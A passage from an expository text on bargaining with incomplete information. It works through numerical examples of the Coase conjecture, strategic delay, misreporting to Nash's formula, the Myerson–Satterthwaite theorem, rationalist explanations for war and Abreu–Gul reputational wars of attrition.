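In equilibrium, low-cost Bs cannot all accept the demand of 9 in round one. If they did, a refusal would prove that B's cost was high, and A would then demand 6. A low-cost B could therefore refuse, accept the demand of 6 a round later, and keep 3, which is worth 2.7 in round one. Accepting 9 immediately would leave it with 0.

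Low-cost Bs cannot all refuse either. If they did, A would learn nothing from a refusal, would still put the chance of low cost at 0.8, and would demand 9 again. A low-cost B that expected this would gain nothing by waiting, so it would accept if A demanded a cent less than 9 in round one.

So some low-cost types accept and others hold out. To be willing to do either, a low-cost B must expect the second demand to be 9 as well, which leaves it with 0 both ways. A is willing to demand 9 in the last round only if the chance of low cost is still at least 2/3. If a share *h* of the low-cost types hold out, that chance after a refusal is

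0.8*h* / (0.8*h* + 0.2),

which equals 2/3 when *h* = 1/2. If fewer held out, A would lower its demand to 6 and they would all want to wait. If more held out, A could shave a cent off its first demand and bring the share back to half. The share can also be read as the probability that a single low-cost B refuses.

A demands 9 twice, with these results:

| | Probability | Worth to A in round one | Contribution |
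|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost B accepts in round one | 0.4 | 9 | 3.60 |
| Low-cost B accepts in round two | 0.4 | 8.1 | 3.24 |
| High-cost B refuses both times | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A's expected payoff is 6.84, and no other first demand does better. If low-cost Bs know that A will demand 6 next, the most they would all accept immediately is 6.3, which leaves each with the 2.7 it could get by waiting. Starting at 6.3 gives A 0.8 × 6.3 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 6.12. If A's first demand were between 6.3 and 9, half of the low-cost types would still hold out, and A would get less from those who accepted than it would by demanding 9.

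If A could commit in advance to demanding 9 and nothing less, holding out would be pointless, and A would get 7.2. Being able to make a second demand therefore lowers A's payoff by 0.36, the loss from collecting 3.6 a round late. B does not gain this 0.36, because a low-cost B keeps 0 in either case.

### Falling demands and the Coase conjecture

Further rounds make matters worse for A:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
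|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first demand | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.3 |
| A's expected payoff | 7.20 | 6.84 | 6.40 | 6.12 |
| A low-cost B keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| A high-cost B | no deal | no deal | no deal | accepts 6 in round two |

With three rounds, A still does best by insisting on 9 until the end. With four or more, A would lose too much by waiting that long, so it opens at 6.3, every low-cost B accepts, and A lowers its demand to 6 for the high-cost Bs that remain. The same happens if there is no last round. A's first demand is then 9 − 3*d*, where *d* is the discount factor, so it approaches 6 as the loss from waiting shrinks. With *d* = 0.99, A opens at 6.03 and expects to get 6.01. A low-cost B gets almost the same terms as a high-cost B, although A thinks that four out of five Bs have low costs.

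Ronald Coase predicted this in 1972 for a monopolist selling something durable. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses Coase's own example, the US government selling federal land. Once the government has sold to the keenest buyers at a high price, it will want to cut the price for the rest. The keenest buyers foresee the cut and wait for it, so the government ends up competing with its own later sales. According to the Coase conjecture, as the time between offers shrinks to zero, the seller's first price falls to the lowest price that any type of buyer would hold out for, and trade happens almost at once.

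In an example from Sobel and Takahashi (1983), which Wolitzky works through, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good is worth nothing to the seller. A seller that could commit to one price would ask 0.5 and expect a profit of 0.25. Without commitment and with no limit on the number of rounds, the seller's first price is 0.24 if the discount factor *d* is 0.9 and 0.09 if *d* is 0.99, and its expected profit is half its first price.

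Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a general version in 1986, and Wolitzky sketches the reason. Buyers who value the good most always buy first, so the seller lowers its price over time to reach those who value it less. If a seller that planned to lower its price slowly skips one price and goes straight to the next, all its later sales come one round sooner, but it gets slightly less from the buyers who would have paid the skipped price. When rounds are very short, hardly anyone buys in a given round and the next price is only slightly lower, so this loss is tiny compared with the gain from selling sooner. The seller therefore keeps cutting its price faster as long as there is any profit left to bring forward.

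The conjecture holds most firmly when everyone knows that a deal would produce some minimum gain, as in the example with costs of 1 and 4, where the gain is at least 6. Bargaining then ends after a finite number of rounds, and there is almost always a single equilibrium. If the gain could be arbitrarily close to zero, Gul and colleagues' result also requires assuming that a buyer facing a new lowest price ignores earlier prices. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that without this assumption, a patient seller can get almost any payoff up to what it would get with commitment. The seller does this by cutting its price very slowly. It keeps to the slow schedule because if it ever cut faster, buyers would begin to expect the rapid cuts that Coase described.

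A small change in B's alternatives also reverses the result. Suppose B can leave at any time for something worth slightly more than nothing. A would never offer the toughest remaining type of B more than that type could get by leaving, so that type has no reason to stay. With a 0.8 chance of low cost, a high-cost B leaves at once. A B that stays must therefore have a low cost, so A can keep its demand close to 9. Wolitzky attributes this argument to Board and Pycia (2014).

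Another exception arises when the types of B want different things, rather than the same thing to different degrees. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who needs the consent of a player with a veto, as Congress needs the president's. In a numerical version of its simplest case, the status quo is a policy of 0, the proposer wants 1, and the other player wants either 0.4 or 0.6. Each prefers policies closer to its ideal. The proposer first offers a policy just below 0.2. A player who wants 0.4 accepts, because it expects the next offer to be 1, which it likes less than the status quo. A player who wants 0.6 also expects an offer of 1, but refuses because 1 is slightly closer to its ideal than the first offer is. After the refusal, the proposer knows which type it faces and can hold out for 1. This works because the more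 reluctant type settles first. When A and B are dividing money, a low-cost B will accept anything that a high-cost B would, so A cannot get the high-cost type to settle first.

### Waiting as a signal

In the Coase argument, B can only answer A's demands as they come. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let each side choose how long to wait before making an offer, and found that B can show that its position is strong by waiting.

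Suppose we adapt the example with costs of 1 and 4 so that A and B split the gains evenly once A knows B's cost, as very patient players do in Rubinstein's model. If B's cost is 1, the gain is 9 and each nets 4.5, so B receives 5.5 of the 10. If B's cost is 4, the gain is 6 and each nets 3, so B receives 7. A low-cost B that could pass as high-cost would receive 7 and net 6 instead of 4.5.

Now suppose A believes that B's cost is high only after B has stayed silent until the deal has lost a quarter of its value. The low-cost B would net 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 by waiting, the same as by settling now, so it has no reason to wait. The high-cost B nets 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 by waiting and only 1.5 by accepting the low-cost terms now, so it waits. A can believe silence but not a statement, because the low-cost B loses more by waiting than the high-cost B does. If the deal loses 10 percent of its value each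 year, B must stay silent for more than two and a half years to be believed.

Making offers more often does not shorten this wait, because A is convinced by the time that passes rather than by the number of refusals. Admati and Perry found that the delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes small.

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the idea to a buyer and a seller who each have a private value. At first neither makes an offer, and each grows more pessimistic as time passes, because a trader with a lot to gain would have made an offer sooner. Eventually either one of them gives up because no worthwhile deal seems possible, or the one with more to gain makes an offer, and its timing reveals that trader's value. The other trader then either accepts or waits longer to show that it has little to gain before making a counteroffer,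 which the first trader accepts. Every worthwhile deal gets made after at most two offers, but always after a delay.

Cramton's result depends on the form impatience takes. A low-cost B loses more from waiting because delay shrinks gains in proportion to their size. If each hour of talks cost every type the same amount, and nobody discounted the future, waiting would not reveal a trader's type. He notes that bargaining then ends after a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. His equilibrium also requires that a trader who has made an offer cannot improve it before the other responds.

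Field evidence partly supports these theories. Wolitzky reports that strikes during union contract talks seem to be more common and longer when there is more uncertainty about private information. But the strikes usually end in a compromise rather than with one side giving in completely. In records of offers on eBay, researchers found the delays and failures that the theories predict, but also more offers to split the difference than they predict.

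### When the informed side makes the offers

In most of this theory, only the side without private information makes offers. If B, who has private information, makes offers, A has to decide what each one reveals, and there are usually many equilibria.

Suppose the chance of low cost is 1/2 and B makes the first offer. If A refuses, it makes one final demand a round later, with a discount factor of 0.9. If A has learned nothing about B's cost, its final demand will be 6, worth 5.4 now, so it accepts any offer of at least 5.4. Now suppose both types of B offer the same amount between 5.4 and 6, such as 5.8. A learns nothing from the offer and accepts it.

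B might offer 5.5 instead. No type of B offers 5.5 in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what A would believe after seeing that offer. A may conclude that only a low-cost B would make it. A would then refuse and demand 9 in the next round, and B would end up with nothing, regardless of its cost. Both types therefore offer 5.8. Every other number from 5.4 to 6 can be an equilibrium offer for the same reason, because what A would infer from an unexpected offer deters B from making one.

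One remedy is to restrict these beliefs. Ausubel and Deneckere (1992) considered a case where B has what they called a right to remain silent, which means that B can make offers nobody would accept and A won't draw unfavourable conclusions from them. Wolitzky explains that B can then expect to do as well as when A makes all the offers.

*Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2019) takes a more recent approach that gives the bargainers more to offer. In its example, Alice and Bob divide a cake that is part chocolate and part strawberry. Alice knows Bob's tastes, but he does not know hers. If she prefers strawberry and he prefers chocolate, she does best when he thinks her tastes are close to his, because he will then give her some chocolate as well.

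Each player may propose a division, a menu of divisions for the other to choose from, or a menu of menus. "I cut, you choose" is a simple menu of menus. Pęski proved that, as the players become very patient, Bob can get only one result. He offers the menu that is best for him among those that give every type of Alice at least what she would get if he knew her tastes. Some waste remains, since the division she chooses may not be the best one for the pair.

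The proof uses both kinds of menu. Alice can pick from Bob's menu without worrying about what her choice reveals, because the bargaining ends once she chooses. She can protect herself from Bob's suspicions by offering him a choice of menus, designed so that whatever he believes, he will accept one that gives her the payoff she is due. This is possible because her types differ in what they like, and none is simply weaker than the others. If the players may only propose single divisions, there can again be several equilibria. In one of them, every type of Alice gets the worst payoff she could get under any belief Bob might hold.

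Unlike in the Coase conjecture, Bob keeps much of his bargaining power even though he has no private information. But the result does not extend to a cake with three or more parts. For that case, Pęski constructed an equilibrium in which some types of Alice get less than they would if Bob knew their tastes. He mentions a real case that resembles the model, the pension talks between three Ontario universities and their employees from 2016 to 2018. The universities cared only about the total cost and were unsure which benefits the employees valued most. They eventually proposed a menu of options, and the employees' side picked one.

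### Misreporting to a formula

The parties could instead agree to report their preferences and let a rule choose the deal. If the rule is Nash's formula, an agent can gain by lying when the other is honest, as in the 3/1 game. But if both agents in that game claimed that the other's plug was worthless to them, the formula would choose the same fair coin flip as if both had been honest, and neither would gain.

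The lies do not always cancel out. Suppose A and B divide 10 in cash, and A's utility from an amount *x* is *x* while B's is √*x*. B is averse to risk, and would be as happy with 2.5 for certain as with an even chance of 10 or nothing. If B's share is *y*, Nash's formula maximises

(10 − *y*) × √*y*,

which is largest when 10 − *y* = 2*y*, so B gets 3.33. If B claims that its utility is also linear, the formula maximises (10 − *y*) × *y* and B gets 5. Its true utility rises from 1.83 to 2.24. Nash's formula gives less to a bargainer who is more afraid of losing the deal, so B gains by hiding its fear. A cannot retaliate, as long as neither side may claim to enjoy risk, because its honest report is already as bold as the rules allow.

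When two bargainers divide a single good, each does best by claiming to be as little averse to risk as it can, whatever the other reports, and the two end up with equal shares. Crawford and Varian (1979) established this general result in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, and Kıbrıs (2002) summarises it in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, objected that someone who is willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming indifference to risk. In his version of the game, the parties may also claim to enjoy risk, and if their combined claims are too greedy, a coin toss decides who gets everything. This game has many equilibria. In the example above, B can end up with anything from 2.5 to 5, because B would rather take the toss than accept less than 2.5, and A would rather take it than accept less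 than 5. A side that can commit to its report first can choose the split within this range, so both sides have a reason to commit first even when they have agreed on the formula.

With several goods to divide, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is best in every case. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered a market in which both parties start with equal incomes and buy the goods they want. He showed that any allocation this market could reach under their true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they misreport. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes those of Nash and Kalai and Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs adds that, with two agents, the equilibria in which both report linear utilities lead only to such allocations. Other equilibria exist, however, and the agents may end up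 with an allocation that both would gladly change.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure cannot prevent all losses from private information. Suppose a seller values an object at *s* and a buyer values it at *b*, and each knows only its own value. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if *b* could be either above or below *s*, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidies can guarantee that the two trade exactly when *b* is greater than *s*. The theorem covers every sequence of offers, delays and announcements.

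Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere explain why in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000). One way to make both sides honest is to give each of them the entire gain from trade. The buyer pays the seller's stated value, *s*, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value, *b*. Each gains *b* − *s*, so neither can do better by lying, but every trade leaves a deficit of *b* − *s*. The procedure could charge both sides an entry fee to cover this, but the fee cannot exceed the gain expected by the type that expects least, or that type will stay away. If both values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 expect to gain nothing, so there can be no fee. Ausubel and colleagues show that the fees always fall short when it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. Changing the procedure does not help, because any efficient and honest procedure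 must give each type the same expected payoff as this one, apart from a fixed fee or bonus.

The unavoidable loss can be modest. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure captures 84 percent of the possible gains. In that procedure, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium, a seller with value *s* names 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* names 2*b*/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if the gain is at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.517, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.483, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

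This procedure requires both sides to commit to walking away when the named prices reveal a positive gain of less than 1/4, which happens with probability 7/32. Real bargainers might not honour that commitment, since they would know that a deal was worthwhile. In Cramton's equilibrium with delays, they would eventually trade. He calculates that 43 percent of types prefer that equilibrium, although the average trader does worse in it.

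The theorem depends on several conditions. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible if the two values are correlated. If the values are known and the parties are unsure only about each other's patience, they can trade at a price between the two values. Competition also reduces the loss. With *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*², so it is very small with ten on each side.

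The theorem does not apply to the example with costs of 1 and 4, because everyone knows that a deal is worth making. A demand of 6 would always succeed. When a high-cost B refuses a demand of 9, the deal fails because A gambled on getting more.

Even when both sides know they could gain from trade, they may not reach a deal if the hidden fact affects what the object is worth to both of them. Suppose an object is worth *s* to the seller and 1.5*s* to the buyer, and only the seller knows *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller accepts a price *p* only if *s* is below it, so when a sale takes place, the object is worth an average of *p*/2 to the seller and 0.75*p* to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses on average at every price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure can produce any trade either.

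### War and the incentive to misrepresent

Political scientists have used the same ideas to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to its expected result. One of his answers was that states have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

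Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 10, so A expects 50 from fighting. War would cost B either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B would concede up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war, whatever B's cost. But A can also demand 90, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. Demanding 90 gives A more on average than demanding 70 if the chance that B's cost is 30 is above 1/2. If that chance is 0.8, A expects 82 from demanding 90, compared with the 70 it could get for certain, and there is a 0.2 chance of war. B cannot prevent the war by announcing that its cost is only 10, because it would announce the same thing if its cost were 30.

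Fearon also considered states that cannot trust each other to keep a settlement and prizes that they cannot divide. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) describes a source of conflict that seems to fit none of Fearon's explanations. It can arise when one side sees the other's claim only roughly, as when a state builds an installation on a disputed island and its rival cannot tell whether it is civilian or military. If the rival always accepted, the claimant would take more than the rival could tolerate. The rival must therefore sometimes fight, even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. In the most peaceful equilibrium in which the rival ever accepts, the claimant takes all the gains from peace and the rival fights only if the claim looks large enough. If the errors in what the rival sees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the prize, the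 chance of conflict is about 4.5 percent by Wolitzky's formula.

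## When a repeated demand ends in acceptance

When the plug dispute has no known last turn, it has other equilibria besides the two in which one firm accepts at its first chance. In these, both firms hold out for a while, and either may be the one to give in. They are easiest to derive in continuous time, where an agent can accept at any moment. A payoff *t* periods away is then worth *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> times the same payoff now, where *r* is the discount rate. With *r* = 0.1, a payoff one period away is worth 0.905 times as much as it is now, close to the earlier discount factor of 0.9.

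Suppose A could accept B's option now and get 1. Holding out for a short time Δ costs A *r*Δ, the interest on that 1. But B may give in during that time, and A would then get 3 instead of 1. If B gives in at a rate of λ per period, this chance is worth 2λΔ to A. The cost and the gain are equal when

λ = *r*/2.

Each side is willing to accept at a random moment only if the other gives in at rate *r*/2. If B gave in faster, A would never accept, and if B gave in more slowly, A would accept at once.

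With *r* = 0.1, each agent gives in at a rate of 0.05, so the standoff ends at a rate of 0.1 and lasts 10 periods on average. Each agent is willing to accept at the start, so each has an expected payoff of exactly 1. Greater impatience does not change this payoff. At *r* = 0.2, the standoff lasts only five periods on average, but the delay still destroys half the value of the deal.

| Equilibrium | A expects | B expects | Average delay |
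|---|---|---|---|
| B accepts at once | 3 | 1 | none |
| A accepts at once | 1 | 3 | none |
| Both hold out for a random time | 1 | 1 | 10 periods |

When both hold out, each can expect only what it would have got by accepting. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) explains that there are also equilibria in between. In these, one agent accepts at the start with some probability *q*, and if it does not, both then accept at the usual rate. If B is that agent, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q*, which can be anything from 1 to 3. The cost of waiting therefore does not determine which agent accepts.

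### Agents that never accept

Now suppose there is a small chance that A's plug would lose B money, so that a deal on A's terms is worth −1 to B instead of 1. This B prefers no deal to A's option and will never accept it. A cannot distinguish it from a B that is committed to its demand and cannot accept less, so both count as committed types here, and any other agent is ordinary. An ordinary B can imitate a committed type by repeating its demand, and it earns an information rent if A gives way.

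A demand that every type would restate tells the listener nothing. In a war of attrition, though, ordinary agents sometimes give in, so each repetition is evidence that the speaker is committed. Let *z* be the probability that the listener assigns to this, and let *p* be the overall chance that the speaker gives in during the next period. A committed type restates its demand for certain, so by Bayes' rule the listener's belief after one more period of holding out is

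*z* / (1 − *p*).

When the overall rate of giving in is 0.05, *p* is 4.9 percent, and each further period multiplies the belief by 1.051. A listener who starts at 0.10 will change its mind as follows:

| Periods of holding out | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the speaker is committed | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The speaker repeats the same demand throughout, but later repetitions shift the belief more. The overall rate of giving in stays at 0.05 while fewer and fewer of the remaining speakers are ordinary, so an ordinary speaker must give in at an increasing rate, from 0.056 at the start to 0.19 by period 40.

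An ordinary agent's belief that it faces a committed type cannot go above 1. Once it is certain that it does, it has nothing to wait for and accepts, so a standoff between two ordinary agents must end. This end point leaves only one equilibrium.

### The side with the weaker reputation gives in

Suppose both agents know that A is committed with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.01. If both gave in at a rate of 0.05 per period from the start, B would take 46 periods to become certain that A was committed, while A would take 92 periods to become certain about B.

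This cannot be an equilibrium. An ordinary B would accept for certain at period 46, and A, expecting this, would stop giving in shortly before then. But B was willing to hold out through those last moments only because A might give in during them, so both beliefs must reach 1 at the same time.

B can catch up only at the very start, by accepting immediately with probability

1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9.

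If B does not accept at the start, the probability A assigns to B being committed rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1 = 0.10, the same probability B assigns to A being committed. Both then give in at a rate of 0.05 per period for up to 46 periods, and any agent still holding out after that is committed. A does not accept at the start, because if both agents might, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other did.

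An ordinary A expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and an ordinary B expects 1. Abreu and Gul proved that no other equilibrium exists. These are the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| B accepts at once | 0.900 |
| One side accepts after a standoff | 0.099 |
| No deal, because both are committed | 0.001 |

A gains 1.8 more than it would get by accepting, although A is probably an ordinary agent and B knows that. B gains nothing from the one percent chance that B is committed. Dividing both probabilities of commitment by a thousand would leave these expected payoffs unchanged, because only the ratio of the probabilities matters when the two rates are equal. However, the longest possible standoff would grow from 46 periods to 184. If both probabilities were 0.10, neither agent would accept at the start, and each would expect a payoff of 1.

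Abreu and Gul admit that it may seem strange for such a small doubt to settle so much in their model, just as it may seem strange for slight impatience between offers to determine the whole division in Rubinstein's. They reply that a small initial doubt can become very large as the listener watches the other side hold out, and that this is less obviously true of a small cost of waiting.

### Patience and the size of the demand

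The same method works for agents that differ in other ways. Let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be what agent *i* gets if the other side, *j*, gives in, and let *l*<sub>*i*</sub> be what it gets by giving in itself. To keep *i* indifferent, *j* must give in at the rate

λ<sub>*j*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> *l*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *l*<sub>*i*</sub>).

If *i* never accepts at the start, the other side becomes certain that *i* is committed at time

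*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = −ln *z*<sub>*i*</sub> / λ<sub>*i*</sub>.

Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe this as a race to a reputation of 1. The shorter of the two times is the latest moment at which an ordinary agent still holds out. If *j* would take longer, it accepts at the start with probability

1 − *z*<sub>*j*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−λ<sub>*j*</sub>/λ<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

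and expects *l*<sub>*j*</sub>. Its opponent expects the average of *h*<sub>*i*</sub> and *l*<sub>*i*</sub>, weighted by the chance that *j* accepts at the start.

Patience helps an agent win the race. Suppose each agent is committed with probability 0.01, and A's discount rate is 0.1 while B's is 0.2. A must give in at a rate of 0.1 and B at a rate of 0.05. A, the more patient agent, has to give in faster because B would otherwise be unwilling to wait. A's holding out is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than B's is. B would become certain that A is committed in half the time A would need to become certain about B, so B accepts A's demand at the start with probability 0.9.

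A harsh demand has the opposite effect. It weakens an agent's position by leaving the other side with little to lose by refusing. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 and equal discount rates, if A's plug is worth only 0.5 to B and both know this, B loses less by waiting, so A gives in at a rate of just 0.02. B would then need 115 periods to become certain about A, while A needs only 92 to become certain about B. A therefore loses the race despite its stronger reputation. It accepts at the start with probability 0.37 and expects 1 instead of 2.8.

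### Very small doubts

Differences in the rates matter more as committed types become rarer. In the example where B is twice as impatient as A, B accepts at the start with probability 0.9 if each side is committed with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.99 if each is committed with probability 0.0001. As the probabilities of commitment shrink towards zero together, the side with the slower rate becomes certain to accept at the start, and the delay disappears.

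The limit can be a poor guide when the agents are nearly alike. Suppose A's discount rate is 0.1 and B's is 0.11. If each is committed with probability 0.01, B accepts at the start 34 percent of the time. If each is committed with probability one in a million, B accepts at the start 72 percent of the time. Raising that to 99 percent would require a commitment probability of 10<sup>−22</sup>. If the agents are exactly alike, they waste half the deal however rare committed types are. In 1995, Compte and Jehiel found a similar loss in a symmetric model, one that remains as committed types become rare. Abreu and Gul replied that almost any difference between the agents would remove it. This is true in the limit, but two similar firms with realistic doubts about each other should still expect delay.

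### When only one side might be committed

If A is known to be ordinary and B might be committed, A accepts B's demand at once. B gets 3 even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it is committed. Roger Myerson established a general version of this result in his 1991 textbook, *Game Theory*.

In the 3/1 game, A holds out only while it thinks B is reasonably likely to give in soon. Each time B doesn't give in, A's belief that B is committed rises, so A must accept by some latest time *T*. But an ordinary B that knows this will not give in during the last 11 periods before *T*, because 3 in less than 11 periods is worth more than 1 now. A would therefore gain nothing by waiting through those periods and should accept before they begin. The same argument rules out any *T* above zero, so A accepts immediately.

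In Myerson's version, the players take turns making offers and can propose any division. If both were known to be ordinary and equally patient, they would split the pie almost evenly, as in Rubinstein's model. But if there is a small chance that one player always insists on a particular share, that player gets almost all of it, even if it is the less patient one. Abreu and Gul compare this result to the Coase conjecture, where the committed type corresponds to the toughest buyer.

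Myerson's players have unlimited time, but *Building reputation at the edge of the cliff* gives players a fixed period in which they can repeatedly revise their actions. Under some conditions, a reputation on only one side leads to last-minute moves and a real risk of failure. When both sides build reputations, there is always some chance of substantial delay.

### Why not propose a compromise?

In the plug dispute, each firm can only hold out or accept. If they could propose lotteries, an ordinary firm might suggest a coin toss instead of giving in. Abreu and Gul show that this would help it little if both sides can make offers often. A committed type would never suggest a coin toss, so the suggestion reveals that the firm is ordinary. By Myerson's argument, an agent known to be ordinary gives in almost at once to an opponent that may be committed. Offering a compromise is therefore no better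 than accepting, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition even though the firms could propose any division.

Turn order matters much less in this setting than in the dispute with a known last turn, where one extra turn changed who won. Once both sides have made their opening demands, the outcome is nearly the same for every schedule of offers, as long as both get frequent turns.

The result also depends on committed types being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with pointing out an exception, a type that demands a certain share but will accept anything above 80 percent of it without saying so. An opponent may then do better by offering the 80 percent than by giving in, and the details of the bargaining procedure can matter again. Fanning and Wolitzky add that real bargainers often change their offers slightly without giving in immediately.

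Good alternatives can also restore compromise. Suppose each firm in the lottery version could leave at any time for a payoff of 1.2. Each would leave rather than accept the other's plug, which is worth only 1, so neither could gain by convincing the other that it was committed. Compte and Jehiel (2002) showed that in such cases ordinary players reveal that they are not committed and agree at once on the terms they would reach without any committed types, which here means a fair coin toss. If the firms could not use a lottery, the same alternatives would prevent any deal. Fanning and Wolitzky note that Compte and Jehiel's result matters most when the only committed types make aggressive demands, because a moderate demand can still be better for the other side than leaving.

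### Choosing what to demand

So far each agent's demand has been fixed. Abreu and Gul also let agents imitate any of several committed types with different demands. If there are many such types and all are rare, an agent's share approaches the other agent's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Rubinstein's model gives the same share when offers are frequent.

Kambe (1999) let the players choose any demand they liked. Each then becomes attached to its demand with some probability *z* and can no longer accept less. As Fanning and Wolitzky report, the players choose demands that are just compatible and would make the reputational race a tie. If A's share is *a*, the race is tied when

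*r*<sub>A</sub> ln(*z*<sub>A</sub>) × *a* = *r*<sub>B</sub> ln(*z*<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − *a*).

With equal patience and probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, A gets two-thirds. In the lottery version of the plug dispute, this gives A's plug a five-in-six chance of being chosen, and the firms expect 2.67 and 1.33, compared with 2.8 and 1 when demands are fixed. They agree at once and waste nothing. A player would lose the race by asking for more and would receive less by asking for less. There is no delay in this model because the players can moderate their demands before either becomes attached to one.

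When Kambe's players choose their demands, they do not yet know whether they will become attached to them. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) argues that political leaders often do know. When Theresa May announced "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations, she had a better idea than her counterparts of how much retreating would hurt her at home. In Sanktjohanser's model, each player knows whether it is committed before it chooses its demand. With this change, there is no longer a single prediction.

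In one of her equilibria, half of all players are committed. They demand one-third of the pie, while ordinary players demand four-fifths. Committed players demand less because they cannot back down if two demands clash. An ordinary player who meets a demand for one-third accepts it at once, and two committed players split the pie evenly. Delay occurs only between two ordinary players, so holding out is a sign of being ordinary, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it is a sign of being committed.

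Committed and ordinary players can also make the same demands. As committed players become rare, symmetric equilibria can give each player an expected payoff anywhere from almost nothing to half the pie. When almost every player is committed, each gets either close to half or close to nothing.

The wide range of outcomes when commitment is rare depends partly on how players interpret unexpected demands. In equilibria where committed and ordinary players make the same demands, players must be certain that anyone who makes an unexpectedly high demand is ordinary. Otherwise, committed players would be tempted to make that demand. If a few players who always demand exactly half are added, the even split is the only such equilibrium outcome that remains as all forms of commitment become rare. Abreu and Gul's unique prediction therefore relies on having some types that do not choose their demands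 strategically.

### Where committed types come from

A committed type can be rational. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2019 model by Deepal Basak in which each player has a private minimum share and loses by accepting less. Players with a high minimum always demand it, and players with a low minimum imitate them before giving in. The only equilibrium is Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. Their model therefore works without binding commitments if an agent prefers no deal to the other agent's option.

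Evolution could also keep committed types in a population. Abreu and Sethi (2003) assumed that flexible bargaining takes a little extra effort and found that committed types then never die out. For every type that demands a given share, there is also one that demands the rest, so a population with types that demand 60 percent would also contain types that demand 40 percent.

Wittbrodt (2025), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, proposes a source of bargaining power that has nothing to do with reputation. His bargainer cannot keep track of how far the negotiation has gone, so it cannot adjust its behaviour to the stage and acts as if it had committed in advance to behaving the same way throughout. It can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because it treats the last minute like any other. Others anticipate this and concede early. The bargainer gains power even if it never makes an offer,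 although in some equilibria the parties reject offers and lose time.

The prediction changes when a committed type is firm because of a hidden cost. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023), a buyer bargains with a seller whose production cost may be high or low. The buyer can offer a price between the two costs. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting that price, so it can credibly hold out forever, and it demands the buyer's entire value. A low-cost seller demands less because it wants the buyer to give in sooner. The buyer has to hold out for a while against the higher demand, or low-cost sellers would make the same demand.

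This delay remains even as types that are committed for other reasons become vanishingly rare, if the two costs are far enough apart and the low cost is likely enough. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, instead considered a player who hides whether it is patient or impatient. If the committed types never change their demands, the players almost always agree very quickly, on the terms that the patient type would get. An agent can therefore cause much more delay by hiding whether it could profitably accept than by hiding how patient it is.

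### When the agents disagree about the odds

The calculations so far also assume that both agents know the probabilities of commitment and agree on them. Suppose instead that each thinks it is the stronger side. A believes that the probabilities are 0.10 for itself and 0.01 for B, B believes the reverse, and each thinks the other shares its view. Each then expects the other to give in at the start with probability 0.9, but neither gives in. If both are ordinary, they then fight a war of attrition in which each gets about 1.07 on average instead of the 2.8 it expected.

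In *Bargaining with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Zhao 2021), the players share an initial estimate of whether the other is committed, but each then receives a private signal about it. Ordinary players who receive bad news, meaning a signal that the other is committed, give in first. Those who receive good news start giving in only after all the pessimists on the other side would have done so. Good news on both sides therefore prolongs the standoff, while bad news can shorten it. Players who expect an accurate signal also tend to open with higher demands, hoping to learn that the other side is weak. Some delay persists even when committed types are extremely rare.

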